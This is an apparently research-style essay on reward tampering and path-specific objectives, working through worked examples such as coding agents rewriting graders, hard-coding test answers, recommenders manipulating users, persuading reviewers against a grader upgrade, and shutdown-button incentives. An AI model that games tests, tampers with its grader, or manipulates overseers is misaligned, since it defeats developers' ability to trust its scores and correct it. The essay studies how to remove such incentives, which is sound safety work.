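| Unenforceable | The designers can write the reward but can't make it stick | The program that computes the reward |
| Illegal | The law forbids rewarding the agent for its influence | The market price of an asset |
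| Structural | The designers choose to leave the state out, so that different parts of a larger system keep separate roles | A performance measure that another agent relies on |

For the grader, the difficulty is enforcement rather than values. We can easily say that the grader should be intact, but we cannot enforce it.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward specification doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. The coding task's specification is already "one point for each test passed", with no mention of the grader. But a specification has no effect until a program carries it out, and here that program is the grader. $Z$ is therefore in the equation for $R$ whatever the specification contains, and rewriting the grader still raises the score. Adding a line to the grader that subtracts 20 points for tampering wouldn't help, because the rewrite would delete that line too and the score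 would still be 10.

In other cases the delicate state has no arrow to the reward, but it affects something that does. For example, a content recommender might be rewarded only for clicks. Its posts can change users' opinions, and those opinions affect which posts users click on. This path from posts through opinions and clicks to the reward is enough to create an incentive to manipulate opinions, even though the reward function doesn't include them.

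Even if a designer removes the incentive, the result is safe only if the state is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at the state are unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily with the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or uses it as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work guards well against accidents but does nothing to stop someone who wants to erase it.

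Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that a reward function's implementation is stable, because engineers can isolate it from the rest of the system. The library edit is a small counterexample, in which an agent that isn't trying to influence the grader breaks it while doing useful work.

### Hard-coded answers

A fifth option for the coding agent is to read the ten tests and write a program that prints the expected answers for those ten inputs and solves nothing else. This program passes all ten tests on the intact grader, so $S = 10$ and $R = 10$. The table applies both measures of tampering to all the options, with "do nothing" as the reference.

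| Action | Total gain | Gain through the code alone | Gain through the grader alone | Loss if the grader is restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the grader | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Edit a shared library | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Hard-code the answers | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Hard-coding gains 8 points, all along the permitted path, so it is not tampering by the path criterion. The designer would still object to it as strongly as to rewriting the grader.

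Real agents have cheated without touching the grader. Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with a test script and most of the test cases in the agent's own directory. Their percentages work out to 13 runs out of 462 with hard-coded answers, and one run in which an agent modified the tests to its advantage or could have done so. Nine of the 13 hard-coded runs came from just nine problems whose tests reject some correct solutions, so an honest agent could hardly pass. The counts are small, and the agents ran on models from 2025.

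By the formal definition, the new option also removes the instrumental control incentive over the grader. Three actions now score 10, and one of them, hard-coding the answers, does so whether the grader is intact or altered. Not every optimal policy therefore depends on the grader's state. Yet the grader is no safer than before, because the agent has no reason to prefer hard-coding to rewriting the grader. If it chooses the rewrite, it still intends to alter the grader by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. Finding no incentive under one set of equations is therefore weak reassurance. Removing the path from the graph gives much stronger reassurance, since the score then does not depend on the grader under any policy.

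It is difficult to count hard-coding as tampering by calling it a corruption of the grader's input, because the tests still report correctly that the program handles those ten inputs. The fake diamonds in Everitt and colleagues' grid, by contrast, change what the sensor reports about the world. Hard-coding does ruin the tests as evidence of whether the program works in general, but the designer had already made the mistake of treating ten inputs as a measure of general correctness before the agent did anything.

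Another repair is to draw a finer graph, which splits $S$ into the tests that pass because the program solves the problem and the tests that pass because it contains memorised answers. The designer could then sever the second path, and hard-coding would count as tampering. However, calculating the effects requires determining which passes are genuine, and a designer who could do that could reward only the genuine passes without severing a path.

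Researchers who classify cheating often make a similar distinction for their own reasons. Everitt and colleagues, for example, distinguish tampering from gaming. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, lists changes to tests and expected outputs separately from code written to fit the visible tests. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort anecdotes about AI systems by whether the system games its training signal or breaks the intended constraints of its environment, though they admit that these categories overlap. Gabor and colleagues count hard-coding and modified tests separately, but call both reward hacking.

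The best reason to distinguish hard-coding from tampering is that they have different remedies. Suppose the designer replaces the ten tests with ten that the agent can't see. The hard-coded program now passes only as many as the unrepaired code would, say two, and the honest fix beats it. The rewritten grader still reports 10 because it ignores the tests. Better tests therefore help against hard-coding but not tampering. Gabor and colleagues' results are consistent with the claim about hard-coding. They held back up to ten test cases per problem, and on problems with sound tests, no hard-coded solution also passed the hidden cases. The remedy is incomplete, though, since three solutions that relied on an unsound shortcut passed every test, visible and hidden.

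The path criterion identifies interference with the process that computes the reward, and it rests on the assumption that the permitted path leads to something worth rewarding. The hard-coding case is therefore a flaw only if one expects the criterion to identify every illegitimate way of raising a reward. The same holds for copying a finished repair from a project's version history, which also raises the score through the code. This limit also applies to training. Of the options in the table, hard-coding has the largest gain through the code, at 8 points against 6 for the library edit and 5 for the honest fix, so an agent that maximises its permitted effect will hard-code the answers.

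## Scoring an agent only on its permitted effects

If a coding agent takes only one action, a trainer can score the permitted effect by running its code against a clean copy of the grader. But real agents act many times. An early action might leave the grader unchanged but alter a configuration file that a later build uses to assemble the grader. The value of an early action also depends on what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective, which scores an action only by its effect on reward along permitted paths, covers such sequences.

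### Splitting the state and cutting the arrows

Farquhar and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent acts in a series of steps, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. They split the state at each step $t$ into a robust part $S_t$ and a delicate part $Z_t$. The agent sees both before it chooses its action $A_t$. The total reward over all steps is the return, $\mathcal{U}$.

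In the causal influence diagram, the action and both parts of the state at one step can affect both parts of the state at the next. The objective cuts two kinds of arrow at every step from the one where the agent is choosing until the end.

| Arrow | Treatment | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| $A_t \to S_{t+1}$ | Keep | The agent edits the code |
| $A_t \to Z_{t+1}$ | Cut | The agent edits the grader |
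| $S_t \to Z_{t+1}$ | Cut | A changed configuration file alters the grader at the next build |
| $S_t \to S_{t+1}$ | Keep | Code stays as the agent left it |
| $Z_t \to Z_{t+1}$ | Keep | A grader that was faulty yesterday is faulty today |
| $Z_t \to S_{t+1}$ | Keep | The grader writes a log file into the project |
| $S$ and $Z$ into reward | Keep | The score depends on the code and the grader |

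Cutting only the direct arrow from action to delicate state would not be enough, because the agent could still influence the grader through the configuration file. The arrows out of $Z$ can stay, because once the agent's actions cannot affect $Z$ in the modified graph, those arrows carry none of the agent's influence. They also let the agent take the state of $Z$ into account.

The objective also needs a default action $\bar a$, which serves as the reference action in Pearl's definition, and a policy $\pi$ for all later steps. The later policy matters because an incentive at one step can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a lock that opens only if an agent sets both of its digits to 9. An agent that sets the first digit to 9 has an incentive to control the second, but an agent that sets the first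 to 8 does not, because the lock will stay shut whatever it does next.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that later actions follow the policy the agent currently expects to use, which leaves a single decision to analyse. Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that this kind of assumption can mislead, because policies adapt when circumstances change. But the assumption does little harm when ruling out incentives. Carey proved that if the graph test finds no incentive when the other decisions are treated as ordinary chance variables, then there is none under any policy the agent follows at those decisions.

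With these choices made, the path-specific objective for an action $a$ is its path-specific effect on the return,

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a} = SE_{G'}(a,\bar a;\,\mathcal{U}),$$

where $G'$ is the graph without the cut arrows and $SE_{G'}$ is Pearl's effect of switching from $\bar a$ to $a$ when only the arrows in $G'$ transmit the change.

### Proposition 1

This definition looks laborious to compute, since it involves rewriting the equations of the whole model. Proposition 1 in Farquhar and colleagues reduces it to something simpler:

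$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a} = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}} - \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the return when the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, but the delicate state takes the values it would have had under the default action. The constant is the return under the default action, which is the same for every candidate action and so does not affect which one scores best.

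The proof follows from Pearl's construction, in which the variable at the head of a cut arrow receives the value that the variable at the tail has in the default world. At the next step, $Z$ therefore receives the default action and the default robust state. Its only other inputs are its own previous value, which the present action cannot change, and noise, which is the same in both worlds, so $Z$ takes its default value. The same holds at every later step, because $Z$'s previous value is then also its default value. Everything else in the model responds to $a$ as usual, so the return is calculated in the ordinary way with $Z_{\bar a}$ in place of $Z$.

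The proposition also states that the cut graph admits no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state. By the graph test, this holds because no directed path now runs from the action to any later $Z$. The real environment still has the arrows that the designer removed, but incentives are defined relative to a decision problem, and an agent trained on this objective is optimal for the problem described by the cut graph. In that problem, the agent gains nothing by altering the grader. Carey describes the agent's task as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable. Its actions can still affect the variable as a side effect.

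### The training loop

The designer needs a simulator or some other way to estimate counterfactual outcomes. Experiments alone are not enough because $S_{t+1}$ is a recanting witness, meaning that it affects the reward both directly, along a permitted path, and through later values of $Z$, along a severed one.

1. **Choose the variables and the cut.** The designer decides which parts of the world belong to $S$ and which to $Z$, draws the graph, and removes the arrows from actions and robust state into $Z$.
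2. **Forecast $Z$ under the baseline.** Starting from the present state, the trainer works out how the delicate state would evolve if the agent behaved in the default way. For a coding agent the forecast may simply be that the grader stays as it is.
3. **Simulate the return of each candidate action with that $Z$ imposed.** The robust state responds to the action, later actions follow $\pi$, and the delicate state follows the forecast. If a simulated action rewrites the grader, the simulator puts the forecast grader back before computing the reward.
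4. **Update the policy.** The trainer makes the actions with higher simulated returns more likely.
5. **Act, and repeat from the real next state.** The agent takes an action in the actual environment, where nothing is cut. The trainer observes what happened to both $S$ and $Z$ and returns to step 2.

The last step matters because the imposed values exist only in the simulation. If the delicate state really changes, the agent sees the change, and the next forecast can start from the new state.

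Parts of the delicate state may be hidden from the agent. Farquhar and colleagues note that the method still works if the designer knows the hidden parts, but the designer must then compute the objective because the agent lacks the information needed.

### What the forecast may depend on

The forecast must be the same for every action under comparison. If the trainer instead imposed the value of $Z$ that each action would actually produce, the simulated return for rewriting the grader would use the rewritten grader, and the score would be 10 again. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this recovers the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. The same problem arises when the forecast depends on the action indirectly. If the trainer forecasts the grader by building it from the configuration file as the agent has just left it, the action can again affect the score through the robust state.

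The forecast also should not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard proofs that reinforcement learning converges to a good policy assume that the problem stays the same while the agent learns. If the imposed $Z$ comes from the agent's current policy, every update to the policy also changes the scores of all the actions.

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised an earlier version of the idea, Chris Olah's suggestion that an agent could maximise its reward while ignoring its effect on, for instance, the source code that computes the reward. In Taylor's version, the ignored variable follows the distribution that the agent's own choices produce, and a policy is optimal if it is a best response to that distribution.

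Taylor's example has an agent that makes paperclips and a button that shuts it down. The ignored variable is whether someone presses the button. The table gives the utility of each action when the trainer sets the button as pressed or not pressed.

| Action | Actual state of the button | Utility if "pressed" is imposed | Utility if "not pressed" is imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Not pressed | 10 | 0 |
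| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 0 | 9 |

No single action is a best response to the state it produces. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, so it would have done better to make ten paperclips. If it makes ten paperclips, someone presses the button, so it would have done better to shut down. A trainer who kept updating the policy to the best response would switch it between these two actions forever.

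Taylor shows that a solution always exists if the agent may randomise. In this example, the agent mixes shutting down with making ten paperclips, and the payoffs in the table imply that it chooses each with probability 1/2. Each action then has an expected utility of 5 if the button is treated as independent of the agent's choice. Both actually earn 0, because shutting down makes no paperclips and making ten causes the button to be pressed.

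A fixed forecast removes the circularity. If the designer imposes "not pressed" throughout, the best action is to make ten paperclips. Destroying the button would only leave the agent with one fewer paperclip.

Suppose the coding agent's current policy is to rewrite the grader, and the trainer uses that policy for the forecast. The imposed grader is then the rewritten one, which gives everything a 10. All actions get the same score, so their advantages are zero and training does not correct the policy. Rewriting the grader also satisfies Taylor's condition for optimality, since no other action scores higher.

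### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a very small environment, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, the ice cream has mostly melted by the time it arrives. A person is blocking the short route, but the agent can push them into a river next to the path. The delicate state is the person's position, which has only two values.

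| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges first and then takes the short way, for a return of 10. The path-specific agent plans with a fixed forecast that the person stays where he currently is. While he is on the path, the short way is blocked in every simulation, even after barging, because the simulator puts him back. No plan then returns more than the long way, which gives 1.

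With the printed payoffs, barging and then taking the long way would also score 1 in the simulation. Any discount for delay would break this tie in favour of setting off at once. The tie shows that the objective makes the agent indifferent to moving the person, not opposed to it.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent has a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step. This agent sometimes barges by accident. At the next step the person is already in the river and he is now forecast to stay there, so the short way scores 10 and the agent takes it.

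The results were judged by an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 points for barging. None of the agents trained on this return. It represents what the designers really want, which they can write down here only because the example is simple.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Path-specific return | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | – | −1 |
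| Path-specific, deterministic | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long way, or the short way after an accident | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last row can be checked roughly by hand. If a random action means one of the two that the agent did not intend, the person ends up in the river in about 5% of episodes, after which the agent collects about 9.5 on average. This gives an ordinary return of about 1.45 and an oracle return of about 0.87, close to the reported figures. An agent that kept to the long way after an accident would get an oracle return of only about 0.45, because it would incur the same penalty for barging but usually miss the better ice cream.

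The path-specific agent takes advantage of a change in the delicate state, whether it caused the change by accident or something else did, but it has nothing to gain from causing one. A cruder method, such as hiding the person's position from the agent, would prevent it from adapting in this way. The experiment has only two positions and three actions, so it illustrates the mathematics but can't show that the method works in realistic settings, where someone would have to build the simulator.

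The ability to adapt is sometimes harmful. If the delicate state is a grader and the agent accidentally breaks it, a forecast that starts from the present state will impose the broken grader from then on, and every later action will score 10. For a grader, the designer would do better to impose the clean copy saved at the start.

The experiment's simple forecast also avoids a problem with the formal definition, which applies the later policy $\pi$ in the default world as well. Suppose $\pi$ is to barge and then take the short way, and the default action is to wait one step. In the default world, the person is on the path at the next step and in the river at the one after. With these positions imposed, waiting scores 10, barging now also scores 10, and the long way scores 1. The agent still gains nothing by barging instead of waiting, as Proposition 1 guarantees, but it has no reason to take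 the long way either, because the score for waiting includes the benefit of a later shove. A forecast based on a separate policy that never barges solves the problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider this option the most principled.

### Penalising change instead

A more obvious remedy for barging is to penalise it, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough penalty would work in this environment. Barging raises the return from 1 to 10, so only a penalty above 9 deters it. To choose the number, a designer must know how bad it is to push someone into a river compared with eating a melted ice cream. For delicate states such as a person's political views, there is no agreed scale for that comparison. The path-specific objective requires a forecast of the delicate state, but no judgment of how bad it would be to change it.

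An impact measure penalizes an agent more the further a variable $Z$ is from some baseline value. Carey points out that this adds a path to the causal graph, from the action through $Z$ and the penalty to the agent's utility. By the graph test, the agent may then have an instrumental control incentive over $Z$, because it gains by keeping $Z$ near the baseline.

Suppose the person blocking the path is about to go for a swim, and the designer applies the 11-point penalty if he is in the river for any reason. If he swims, the agent's best return is 10 − 11 = −1. If the agent can keep him on the path, it can take the long way and get 1. The penalised agent therefore has a reason to stop him from swimming, while a path-specific agent does not and takes the short way once he is in the water.

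If the person instead falls into the river by accident, an agent penalized for his being there would have a reason to pull him out if it could. The path-specific agent walks past him to the ice cream because it treats his position as a given, even when it put him there itself.

Carey concludes that the two methods suit different risks. A path-specific objective removes a content recommender's incentive to manipulate its users. If the risk is instead that other people will use the platform to draw users into extremism, the designers may want the system to actively resist the change, and an impact measure gives it an incentive to do so. But the designers must then be able to specify what the users' views should be, or at least which changes to prevent. Ward and colleagues note that using both methods at once is not a simple solution, because the impact penalty brings back some of the incentives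 that the path-specific objective removed.

In the coding example, a penalty for an altered grader has one clear advantage over path-specific scoring. If hard-coding the answers is not an option, the path-specific agent chooses the library edit, which breaks the grader as a side effect. A penalty of more than 3 points would make an ordinary agent prefer the fix, which scores 7, to the library edit or the rewrite, which would each score 10 minus the penalty. However, the penalty would have to come from a program that the agent can't alter, and it would give the agent a reason to obstruct a developer who wanted to replace the grader with a better one.

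### The cost in ordinary reward

An agent trained on permitted effects will often earn less of the reward its designers wrote down than an agent that successfully maximises that reward by any route, and it can never earn more. In the deterministic barging experiment, the difference is 9 points out of 10. If a coding agent could choose only between fixing the code and rewriting the grader, the path-specific agent's reported score would be 7 instead of 10.

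Farquhar and colleagues assume that the reward function leaves out something the designers care about, so they do not regard the low return as a defect. The agents' ranking reverses on the oracle return, where the deterministic path-specific agent scores 1 and the standard agent scores −1. Designers have no oracle outside such toy examples, and a team that compared the two agents by their recorded reward would choose the standard agent, which barges.

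Some of the lost reward may be legitimate. If a bug makes the original grader reject correct programs, an agent that fixes the bug helps its developers and scores higher because its correct code now passes. The objective excludes this gain because the repair affects the reward through the grader. The simulator still scores the code with the original, faulty grader.

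## What value stands in for a severed path

When the designer cuts the arrow into the grader $Z$, $R$ still needs a value for $Z$. The agent's action no longer supplies one, so the designer must supply a replacement, called the baseline value. Any baseline value that does not depend on the agent's action removes the incentive to alter $Z$, whether it is a clean copy of today's grader, next month's grader, or a broken grader that gives every program a 3. But an agent trained against the broken grader would learn nothing, and one trained against next month's grader might write different code from one trained against today's.

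### Three kinds of forecast

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the value $\bar z$ that the simulator imposes on the delicate state $n$ steps from now. Their formulas start from the current robust and delicate states, $s_t$ and $z_t$.

| Baseline | Value imposed | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | A default policy $\bar\pi$ worth trusting, and a simulator of the whole system |
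| State baseline | $\bar z \sim \hat p(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | A rule $\hat p$ for how the delicate state usually changes |
| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | A record of the delicate state, and little change to come |

For a policy baseline, the designer simulates what would happen if $\bar\pi$ chose all the actions from now on, and takes the delicate state from that simulation. This forecast can be a bad baseline because the simulator is poor or because the default policy is less harmless than it looks. Suppose the default for a news recommender is last year's system, which already made its users angrier every month. The forecast then predicts increasingly angry users, and the new system scores well by catering to them.

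A state baseline needs only a regularity, such as "users slowly grow fonder of their favourite topic", rather than a default policy. Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a special case of the policy baseline that averages over what the policy does. This averaging is also a weakness, because designers usually learn the regularity from data that depend on how someone was acting at the time, and it may not hold for an agent that acts differently.

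Holding the state fixed is the easiest option, but it works badly when the state would have changed anyway. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist if an AI system shows him conspiracy content and reverts if it stops. He rates such content at −100 before the change and +100 after it. A system that maximises his ratings as they come in accepts one rating of −100 to get +100 every time after that.

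A system that holds Bob's present views fixed won't show him the content if he isn't yet a conspiracy theorist, because every simulated Bob hates it. But if he is already one when the system starts serving him, every simulated Bob loves the content, so the system keeps showing it to him forever, although he would recover if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and describe it for systems that optimise a model of the user's initial preferences. The system gains nothing by keeping Bob as he is, but does so as a side effect of treating his views as permanent.

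### A grader that is due for an upgrade

The choice of baseline can change an agent's behaviour even when nobody's preferences are at stake. Suppose a coding agent can write fast code or careful code. Fast code scores 8 under version 1 of the grader, the current version, and 4 under the stricter version 2. Careful code scores 6 under both. The reviewers install version 2 with probability 0.8 if the agent submits work, and never if it is idle. The agent can also write fast code and persuade the reviewers not to upgrade, which always works.

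If $p$ is the forecast probability of version 2, fast code has an expected score of $8 - 4p$ and careful code has a score of 6. Fast code therefore has the higher expected score when $p$ is below one half.

| Source of the grader's version | Chance of version 2 | Fast code | Careful code | Fast code plus persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each action really causes (no cut) | 0.8, or 0 after persuasion | 4.8 | 6 | 8 |
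| Present version held fixed | 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Default policy: stay idle | 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Default policy: submit ordinary work | 0.8 | 4.8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Rule from a log in which the agent was idle half the time | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 6.4 |

If the path is not cut, the agent persuades the reviewers. Cutting it with any of the four baselines removes the incentive to do so, because persuasion then adds nothing to the score of fast code. The ranking of the two honest options depends on the baseline. With a frozen grader or an idle default, fast code scores 8 and careful code scores 6. With a working default, careful code still scores 6, but fast code scores only 4.8.

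An agent that learns to write fast code under the idle default will then submit it, and its own submission will trigger the upgrade four times out of five. It will actually average 4.8 points, 1.2 fewer than careful code would have earned. The agent loses these points because it trained for a grader that it will seldom face. Nobody has tampered with anything, and the choice between fast and careful code doesn't affect the grader.

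A state baseline can be wrong even when the log it comes from is accurate. Version 2 arrived in 40% of the logged periods, but that figure mixes periods when the agent was working with periods when it was idle, and doesn't match the rate for either. Still, the designer doesn't need an exact forecast, because any estimate above 0.5 for a working agent leads to careful code.

All this assumes that the grader in force when the work comes in is the right one to use. If version 2 were a mistake that the reviewers would soon regret, version 1 might grade the code better, and freezing version 1 would be right for that reason.

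### Drawing the baseline from the agent's own policy

A designer who doesn't want to choose a default can let the agent's own behaviour determine the forecast. Taylor's post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, does this with two distributions over actions, $d$ and $d'$. Let $B$ be the variable to ignore, $C$ the outcome and $U$ its utility. Then

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\,[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

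The candidate behaviour $d'$ produces the action $A'$, which affects the outcome directly. A separate action $A$, drawn from $d$, determines $B$. A distribution $d$ is optimal if it is a best reply to itself, that is, if $d \in \arg\max_{d'} v_d(d')$. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a $d$ exists, but it may have to be a mixture, as in the game with the shutdown button.

The rule works fairly well for the grader at first. Whether the agent writes careful code or fast code, the forecast is that version 2 arrives with probability 0.8, and the best reply to that forecast is careful code. The designer gets the result of the working default without having to name one. But persuasion is also one of its own best replies, just as rewriting the grader was. It leads to a forecast of version 1, under which nothing scores more than 8. A small penalty for persuading would break the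 tie with plain fast code and leave careful code as the only solution, but that is a thin margin to rely on.

Solutions are harder to find when the agent acts repeatedly. In a ten-step version of the shutdown game, a person presses the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. The utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of steps spent shut down if somebody does. Taylor proposes making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shutting down in both cases, for an expected utility of 5. A commenter found a better response to the forecast this policy produces: make eight, look at the button, then shut down if it has been pressed and make two more if it hasn't. This has an expected utility of 6, so Taylor's policy isn't optimal.

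The discussion arrived instead at a mixture in which the agent shuts down at once with probability 4/9, and otherwise makes paperclips until someone presses the button. This agent calculates that it can expect about 5.6, but it actually gets about 1.1 because the button always ends up in the worse state for its action.

Commenters also objected that such an agent ignores evidence about the severed variable. Suppose it sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses a button if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and any other combination is worth nothing. An agent that made paperclips after heads and staples after tails would earn 2.5 on average. Under Taylor's rule, however, the agent calculates as if the button had a one-half chance of being pressed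 whatever the coin shows. Paperclips then have an expected value of 1.5 and staples 1, so the agent always makes paperclips.

One participant defended this result because the coin matters only through the button, and the aim was to ignore the button. The reply was that we want something more discriminating. An agent that sees people getting ready to shut it down should be able to wind up its work safely, without trying to influence their decision. Farquhar and colleagues' forecasts allow this because they start from the present state, so they already reflect the coin if the agent can see it.

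### Armstrong's version

Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. With $e$ for the background evidence, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_b P(b \mid e) \sum_c U(c)\, P(c \mid a, b, e).$$

An ordinary agent would use $P(b \mid a, e)$ instead of $P(b \mid e)$. Dropping $a$ makes the ignored variable $b$ artificially independent of the action. Computing $P(b \mid e)$ still requires an assumption about how the agent behaves, so this approach also involves two distributions over actions. Taylor's rule requires them to coincide at the solution, whereas Armstrong's version leaves one unoptimised. Armstrong's version is therefore closely related to the policy baseline, and it avoids the search for a fixed point. Armstrong suspected that it might behave oddly, because no particular choice for the second distribution seems natural.

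The comments on the note support this. If the agent is assumed to act at random, nobody would have reason to press the shutdown button, so the agent is sure that nobody will press it and makes no effort to check. One suggested fix is to condition on everything the agent has actually done so far, and to assume randomness only for the action it is now considering. The agent would then start to watch the button once it had done something alarming. But it might prefer to rewrite itself to keep its current forecast forever, because it models the button as independent of its actions.

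Three years later, a commenter found a more serious fault: the formula conditions on $b$ instead of setting it. Suppose the forecast gives a 90% chance that nobody presses the button, and the agent enters a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, planning to press the button itself unless it wins. If nobody pressed the button, the agent must have won, so the formula credits this plan with a 90% chance of the jackpot. Under do($B$ = not pressed), the chance of winning stays at one in a million, because intervening on the button doesn't affect what came before it. Taylor's formula and the path-specific objective both set the value this way, so the trick doesn't work on them.

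### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers who penalise an agent for its side effects have to choose a baseline too, and some have tested the options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the real state departs from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. They tried three baselines in small grid worlds.

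The obvious value to use is the agent's starting state. In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. Eating the sushi irreversibly moves the world away from its starting state, and under two of the three measures of distance, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

Another option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The penalty then gives the agent no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. In another environment, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent removed the vase,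 collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

The stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action. It produced neither fault in these two worlds under any of the measures. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after the agent puts it on the belt, Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures that would follow from each state if the agent then did nothing.

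These faults do not carry over directly to path-specific objectives, because an agent that isn't penalized for change has no reason to take the sushi or smash the vase. A bad baseline makes this agent plan from a false assumption, but gives it no reason to make that assumption true. For example, if the designer froze the position of the sushi, the agent would plan as though the dish would never reach the diner.

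The problem with "doing nothing" as a default carries over to path-specific agents. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Since the crash would have spilled the coffee in the car anyway, the agent is not penalized for spilling it. A path-specific agent with the same default would plan its driving as if its passenger had just been in an accident. Following the road would be a better default, but they note that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the particular task.

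"Doing nothing" can mean either that the agent is present but idle or that nobody deployed it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the second meaning and give the world without an agent its own transition probabilities. They need this baseline to judge performance, not to train the agent. An agent does damage if the result is worse than if nobody had deployed it. The choice of meaning could matter for the grader. An idle agent implies version 1, but no agent at all implies version 2 with probability 0.8, because the team might give the job to an engineer, whose submission would prompt the upgrade just as the agent's does.

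### Resetting the baseline at every step

Farquhar and colleagues' forecasts restart from the real state at each decision, so any change the agent has caused becomes part of the next baseline. The stepwise baseline has the same feature. Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) gives two examples of how it can go wrong in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. In the first, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. An open door is then the default, so the agent has no reason to close it on the way out. In the second, an agent driving a car accelerates towards a red light, and the car will run over a pedestrian if the agent does nothing further. The agent incurs the penalty for this when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes, so it gains nothing by braking.

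Small changes can accumulate in the same way under a path-specific objective. Suppose a recommender makes a user one point more partisan each week, on a 100-point scale, as a side effect of showing him what he likes. After a year he has moved 52 points, but no score includes the total, because each week's forecast starts from the user as he is that week. The agent still has no reason to work towards this drift, because it scores each decision against a forecast that runs to the end of the episode, so no decision gains anything from moving him.

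This protection fails if the trainer scores each turn with the grader as it stood at the start of that turn, then trains on the sum. Suppose a coding agent has three turns, with a score after each. An agent that fixes the code and stops gets 7 + 7 + 7 = 21. An agent that fixes the code, rewrites the grader on the second turn and then stops gets 7 + 7 + 10 = 24. The rewrite doesn't raise the second turn's score, but it raises the third's because the altered grader has become the baseline. The trainer has to carry the forecast from the second turn through to the third so that the rewrite doesn't raise that score either.

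To prevent drift, the designer could run the default policy from the first day of deployment and never reset it. But the imagined world then moves further from the real one, and after a year the recommender is choosing articles for an imagined user who no longer resembles the real one. As a compromise for tasks that give reward only occasionally, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns some. Similarly, the grader's forecast could restart only when the reviewers approve a new version, so that it includes their upgrades but not changes the agent causes by accident.

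### Default actions in a definition of harm

Definitions of harm raise the same question of what to compare an action with. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action $a$, in context $x$ and with outcome $y$, as

$$h(a,x,y) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

The expected harm of an action is how much better off the person would have been on average under the default action $\bar a$, counting only the cases in which they would have been better off. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the rest. 80% of patients survive under either treatment. But relative to no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second, since half of the patients the second one kills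 would have lived without it.

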